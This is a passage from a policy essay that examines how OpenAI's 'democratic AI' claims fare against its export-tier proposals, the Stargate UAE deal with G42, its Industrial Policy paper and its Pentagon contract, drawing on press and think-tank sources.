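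Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, drew on a Business Insider report to compare this harder line with the position of Altman, who still cast the contest as democracies against authoritarians. The two men largely agree about the threat but disagree about the remedy. According to Huxiu's summary of the October interview, Altman said he wanted the US to lead but objected to chip controls meant to benefit only Americans. He added that blocking hardware could not solve the problem in the long run because model weights can be sent over a network.

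His new argument is quite different from the call for additional export controls that GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* attributed to him in July 2024. It is also incomplete, because a country that obtains a model's weights still needs chips to run it for millions of people and to train the next one. Export controls could therefore slow a rival even if every weight leaked. His point about fairness is stronger, because a coalition that denies most of the world the means to build AI can't easily claim to be sharing it.

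By October, Altman's answer was to restrict only the most advanced models and exempt those a generation or two behind from licensing, even if that led to some bad things. This makes spreading AI compatible with keeping a lead, but it also means that countries outside the frontier always get older systems, and that gap could decide a military contest.

### Power inside a democracy

The five steps compare countries and leave out what happens within them. If an American president used AI to escape the control of courts and voters, or if one company came to dominate the economy, the coalition could still be ahead and Altman's condition would still hold. The omission is serious because Altman heads a company whose Charter warns against concentrated power without naming any country.

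In Altman's defense, democracies already have ways to restrain both governments and companies, and an op-ed about foreign policy need not list them. He has since said that "we have to trust in the democratic process" and that government is "supposed to be more powerful than private companies" (quoted in Gizmodo, *Sam Altman Says Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations*). Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) applies OpenAI's phrase "democratic vision for AI" to safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Used this way, "democratic" describes how a society governs AI at home, which is closer to what the Charter clause requires than anything in Altman's five steps.

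The checks may not be enough, for the reason Ball gave about automation, and the op-ed's measures could strain them further. Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that Altman wanted to position the AI industry "as a national champion", meaning one the state supports because national power seems to depend on it. A government that needs a few companies to stay ahead of China will find it harder to break them up, tax them or slow them down. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains more bluntly that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems, which is true of most products, though few companies describe their products as democratic.

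David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". Dellinger warns that Sacks has interests of his own, with nearly 500 reported stakes in companies tied to AI. OpenAI still has the incentive Sacks described, since it would gain commercially if fear of China kept cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

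### ICANN and the atomic agency as models

ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, coordinates the system that connects a website's name to the right computer. The US government established it in 1998 but kept formal oversight through the Commerce Department, which had to approve changes to the master list of domains such as "com" and "org". The department gave up that role in October 2016. This looks like a good precedent for a temporary lead, in which one country builds something, runs it while it is fragile and then gives up control.

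The handover was possible partly because the US had little to lose. Approving changes to the list was largely clerical, and American companies kept their dominant position online after it ended. Other countries also had leverage, because a naming system is useful only if everyone uses the same one. After Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance in 2013, more governments questioned why the US should oversee the system. By then ICANN had years of experience doing the work. The US could also set terms, and in 2014 it ruled out any plan that would put governments in charge.

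AI is different in most of these respects. Much of the value of leading in AI comes from having what rivals lack, so sharing the lead would mean giving up military and commercial advantages. Private companies hold most of the technology, and their shareholders expect a return on it. No body with ICANN's experience is ready to take over. The closest similarity is that other countries have leverage, because they can turn to cheap Chinese models if American terms become too harsh. That might persuade the US to offer wider access, but probably not to give up the best systems.

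The transition was also discouragingly slow. In 1998 the US government intended to complete it by September 2000, but finished 16 years after that date. Altman's op-ed gives no date for sharing the coalition's lead and no condition that would trigger it.

Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace", published the same year, made a harsher proposal but was clearer about how the contest might end. As Transformer summarizes it, an "entente" of allied countries would scale up quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips, then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a militarily superior coalition. Amodei did not explain who would restrain the coalition once it had won.

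The International Atomic Energy Agency is a different kind of model. Since 1957 it has checked that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, while the United States and the Soviet Union built up their own arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliged the nuclear powers to negotiate toward disarmament, but all five that it recognized still have nuclear weapons. Inspection made the technology safer to share without ending the nuclear powers' advantage. According to SiliconANGLE, inspectors can physically examine an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data center.

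Altman returned to the atomic agency as a model in a Financial Times op-ed on 1 July 2026. He proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards, assess risks and provide AI to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", and argued that no single country should dominate the technology. Unlike the 2024 op-ed, this proposal tells outsiders what they must do to get access, but it still gives them no route to an equal share of the lead. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended that the leading democracies accept the companies' offer to help set standards, provided that governments and civil society also helped write them and that the standards were binding.

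## The policy submissions of 2025 and 2026, and two deals that test them

In his 2024 op-ed, Altman called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries but did not say how a country would qualify. OpenAI proposed an answer on 13 March 2025, when Lehane (2025), its vice president for global affairs, sent the White House 15 pages of proposals for the Trump administration's forthcoming AI Action Plan. They covered state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and the government's own use of AI. Lehane wanted the plan to ensure that "American-led AI prevails over CCP-led AI", meaning AI led by the Chinese Communist Party, and he justified nearly every request by competition with China. On copyright, for example, he wrote that if Chinese developers could train on protected works and American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

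### Three principles of democratic AI

Lehane described democratic AI as AI shaped by "the democratic principles America has always stood for", and said these included:

- a free market with free and fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, provided they follow common-sense safety standards and answer for any breach;
- "Preventing government use of AI tools to amass power and control their citizens", and stopping governments from using them to threaten or coerce other states.

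None of these mentions elections, courts or a free press. The third is the closest to the Charter clause and in one respect clearer, because it describes a recognizable wrong without a qualifier like "unduly". But it restrains only governments. The principle of fair competition might restrain a dominant company, though Lehane proposed no antitrust measure to support it.

The principle about governments makes no exception for the United States. Yet in his proposals for federal agencies, Lehane asked for faster security approvals, quicker purchasing and custom models trained on classified data, and suggested no limits on how agencies could use the models. The wording about coercing other states plainly covers attacks carried out with AI, but it may not cover a threat to withhold AI from a country that refuses to cooperate. That threat is the main leverage Lehane's export plan would give Washington.

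### Relief from state laws

Lehane first asked for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. He counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. Under his proposal, companies could volunteer to work with the Commerce Department, share what they knew about their models' risks and capabilities, and use federal sites for testing. In return, they would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would require an act of Congress.

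The figure of 781 overstates the problem Lehane wanted to solve. It includes proposed bills on every aspect of AI, many of which would never pass, whereas he asked for relief only from laws on frontier model security. His example was California's SB 1047. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, recalls that the bill would have required safety plans from developers of advanced models and made them liable for catastrophic harms. The governor had already vetoed it in 2024, after OpenAI opposed it.

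There is a reasonable case for preemption. National security is a federal responsibility, and small companies suffer most from having to follow many different sets of rules. Lehane also argued that states can enforce their laws against American companies much more easily than against Chinese ones. But the bargain would replace mandatory state rules with a federal partnership that companies could decline, and he did not say what the government could do about a model that failed a test. It would also weaken the states' role as a check on federal power while drawing the federal government and the leading AI companies closer together.

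### Which countries would qualify

The Biden administration had written a rule that put countries into three tiers with different limits on buying advanced American chips. India, Singapore and Malaysia were among the countries that faced caps, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their digital infrastructure* (2025). Lehane wanted to keep the three tiers but admit many more countries to the top one.

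| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| I | American allies, and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and are unlikely to let chips leak | No national cap on computing power, subject to security rules |
| II | Countries that have failed to stop American chips or technology from reaching Tier III | Stricter controls, with a path to Tier I |
| III | China, a few countries aligned with it, and any country under a US arms embargo | No access to democratic AI systems |

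Under these tiers, a monarchy that is friendly to the United States and has no elected government would avoid Tier III because it isn't aligned with China, and Tier II if it has kept American chips from leaking. It could then enter Tier I as an ally, or by committing to deploy AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens". That commitment doesn't cover how a country chooses its rulers, so the government might claim to meet it by giving everyone a chatbot while still banning opposition parties. The monarchy could therefore rank above a democracy that had failed to stop chips from leaking. If the monarchy had leaked chips itself, it would go into Tier II, but a data center there could still import advanced chips by meeting Tier I's security requirements and accepting some extra controls.

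One of Lehane's suggested security rules could change this result. It would forbid using data centers for the military or intelligence missions of "human rights violators". If the rule applied to host governments, it might exclude several of America's partners, but Lehane did not say who would decide which governments were violators.

The scheme's defenders could fairly justify the tiers as security policy by arguing that export controls exist mainly to keep chips away from rivals, and that it is easier to check where a chip is than how free a country is. But these are weak reasons to call the tiers democratic. Lehane also described the plan in sales terms. He said the "total addressable market" was the whole world except China and its few allies, and that the government should help as many willing countries as possible commit to American AI. A company that wants as many customers as possible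 has little reason to set a demanding test of democracy.

No government applied OpenAI's version of the tiers. The Trump administration rescinded the Biden rule shortly before it was due to take effect in May 2025, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman defends Trump's AI chip deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*. That month, OpenAI announced a project in a country much like the hypothetical monarchy.

### Stargate UAE

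The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies with no political parties. On 22 May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced that they would build a data center there, in Abu Dhabi, with a capacity of one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. They expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026. The site would be part of a five-gigawatt campus, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025).

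*Introducing Stargate UAE* listed the Emirati firm G42, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as OpenAI's partners. The UAE would invest in OpenAI's American data centers and make ChatGPT available nationwide. OpenAI credited President Trump with making the agreement possible and called the project a step toward a "democratically powered AI network". The announcement included no Emirati commitment on surveillance or free speech.

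OpenAI gave its reasons in a paper on the security of its foreign projects. It wanted to offer countries an alternative to authoritarian AI whose makers would use it "to consolidate power". It promised to approve every person with access to its models and to evaluate the risks of each new model before deploying it abroad. These terms leave control with the company and would make it hard for a host government to take its technology, but they do much less to protect Emirati citizens from a government that uses the models as an ordinary customer.

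Critics raised two objections to the deals. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said there was "no clarity" about how the Gulf states would keep the chips from China. The other objection concerns repression. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI's "Stargate UAE" Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* cites Freedom House and Human Rights Watch on the UAE's arbitrary detention, suppression of dissent and lack of independent media, and relays analysts' fears that the government wants AI for surveillance. TechSpot reported that Altman dismissed critics of the deals as "naive people". Lehane's tiers address Schumer's worry but barely address repression.

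The ownership of G42 strengthens this objection. The company's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother, the country's national security adviser and the head of its largest sovereign wealth fund, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version for UAE* (Albergotti, 2026). It would be hard to find a partner with more concentrated political, military and economic power. OpenAI also has money at stake, since MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025.

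The most persuasive defense of the UAE deal is that refusing it would not make the country freer. The Middle East Institute warned that turning away willing Gulf partners would leave a gap that China would quickly fill. But if China is as short of advanced chips as Amodei believes, it could not fill a gap this large soon, and the United States could have asked for more in return.

By February 2026 OpenAI and G42 were working on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. Albergotti reported that it might restrict some content, and that one person who had worked on it said the UAE hoped it would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE and to tell users when local law blocked an answer. That disclosure is valuable because people who know something is missing can look for it elsewhere. A government chatbot with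 a built-in political line would be much harder to reconcile with the principle about governments, even if it were never used to spy on anyone.

OpenAI had meanwhile dropped the words about threatening or coercing other states from that principle. Its May 2025 announcement of OpenAI for Countries, the program that includes Stargate UAE, defined democratic AI partly as "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", as quoted in The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"*.

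### From American dominance to sharing the gains

Lehane (2025) wrote to the White House again on 27 October 2025, mostly about electricity. China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and the United States had added 51. To close this "electron gap", he proposed a national target of 100 gigawatts a year, roughly double the American figure but less than a quarter of China's. He no longer listed the three principles. Instead he wrote that America's lead "ensures that AI will be built to benefit as many people as possible", which treats broad benefit as a result of the lead and no longer as something a government must commit to.

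Lehane still wanted preemption, now for companies that partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. He conceded that states could be useful "laboratories for democracy" on issues like child safety and education, but said the federal government should lead on national security.

OpenAI changed its emphasis sharply on 6 April 2026, when it published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The company admitted in the paper that the economic gains from AI might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. The remedies in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* include higher taxes on capital, a "Right to AI" to make access affordable for everyone, and legal limits on how governments use AI. The paper also calls for safeguards against "corporate or insider capture",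 such as checking models for hidden loyalties, so that no faction inside a company could secretly use AI to gain power. The March 2025 submission had not treated an AI company's own staff as a danger of this kind.

The best-known idea is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to all citizens. Citizens would gain income but no control over the companies, unless they also had a say in how the fund voted its shares. The fund might even entrench the leading companies. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that it would link social programs to the industry's success. If every household received a dividend from AI profits, a government that broke up or slowed down an AI company would cut its own voters' income. Spreading the investments across the economy would weaken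 this effect but not remove it.

OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory", and many critics doubted that the company would work to enact them. Nemitz points out that OpenAI proposed no mandatory contribution to the fund and left governments and AI companies to work out together how to pay for it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that changes this large would not happen by themselves and that the paper gave cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called the paper a real improvement on earlier documents, but noted that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. The spending is better evidence than the paper of what OpenAI's leaders prioritize,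 because it costs them money and affects who writes the laws.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Welcome to the Machine* objects on libertarian grounds that the plan enlarges the federal role in AI. It praises the proposed limits on government but considers government the more pressing danger. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* is more favorable and finds the plan more ambitious than anything governments had produced. OpenAI kept one promise in August by awarding grants to 14 independent projects, according to its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

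Salvaggio also observes that several of the April ideas, including audits and incident reporting, resemble parts of SB 1047. He allows that OpenAI may have objected mainly to a state making the rules. OpenAI's public policy agenda of 3 June 2026 is some evidence against that explanation, because in it the company supports state efforts to align around frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, which emphasize transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. OpenAI also wants Congress to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models, whereas Lehane had asked for a "purely voluntary" scheme. It still seeks preemption, but only of state laws on the same frontier safety risks, and only once a comprehensive federal framework exists. This would serve the public much better than Lehane's 2025 proposal, because binding federal rules would replace the preempted state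 rules.

The June agenda does not mention China, export controls or tiers of countries. OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, and Altman raised American leadership again in July, so the company had not abandoned the subject. The agenda also contains no policy on limiting how governments use AI, though OpenAI had proposed such limits two months earlier. Five days after the agenda, Altman and Pachocki named governments among those who might hold too much power. By then OpenAI had already had to decide what limits to ask of the US government.

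### The Pentagon agreement

In February 2026 the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was in a dispute with Anthropic. The department wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic wanted explicit bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* reported that Altman told his staff in a memo that OpenAI shared those red lines. Officials mainly objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. After talks failed, the administration said it would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply models for classified work.

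OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gave three red lines. The company's technology was not to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. OpenAI would run the models on its own terms, keep its safeguards in place, and involve security-cleared staff.

The published contract language is weaker than the red lines. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the Department, as the customer, sets part of the limit. On surveillance, the original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal after Anthropic blacklisting* that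 Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, called the added restrictions "window dressing".

OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI partly agreed. He thought the published text seemed to hold the department to existing surveillance law but did not require it to keep its current policy on autonomous weapons forever.

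Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security partnerships, had said that the company "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", such as phone location records. Public criticism led OpenAI to announce stronger language on 2 March. The new terms bar the department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. The department also affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use the service without a new agreement. The surveillance limits still protect only Americans, although OpenAI's Charter promises a duty to humanity.

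Altman admitted that the deal was "definitely rushed" but defended the principle behind it. He was surprised that so many critics trusted unelected executives more than officials who answer to Congress and voters. He wrote that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as though they had more power than the government, and that he would also be terrified of a government that approved of mass domestic surveillance.

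The argument is serious, because an AI company that could veto military decisions would hold public power that nobody had given it, which is a form of the concentration OpenAI warns about. But it doesn't fit easily with the 2025 principle. A supplier that promises to prevent governments from amassing power must sometimes refuse a lawful request, because a government intent on amassing power can often change the law first. OpenAI already concedes this by setting its own red lines. Altman's defense also depends on voters being able to judge what officials do, and the public has seen only extracts from this contract.

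According to Kahn, OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the rest of the contract because it covers a classified system. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* objects that outsiders must therefore take the limits on trust. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told the outlet that OpenAI could settle the matter only by releasing the contract. The word "intentionally" is particularly worrying because American agencies have long collected citizens' data while officially targeting foreigners. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would even count compiling dossiers on citizens from existing databases as "surveillance". The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, and Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but these interests don't affect the critics'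 central point that the public can't check the contract.

OpenAI says it can verify compliance itself through its monitoring systems and cleared staff. That offers more assurance than a written promise alone, but the company would be policing a powerful customer. The only remedy it has described for a violation is terminating the contract. OpenAI would then lose the business, and after what happened to Anthropic, it would also have reason to fear retaliation.

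Outside oversight would require access to records. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's April paper proposed updating freedom of information law so that watchdogs could use AI to examine government actions, and defining when logs of officials' AI use count as federal records. These changes could expose misuse in ordinary agencies, but the law exempts properly classified information. Oversight of the Pentagon agreement would therefore fall mainly to members of Congress who can see classified material, and they would have to ask for it.
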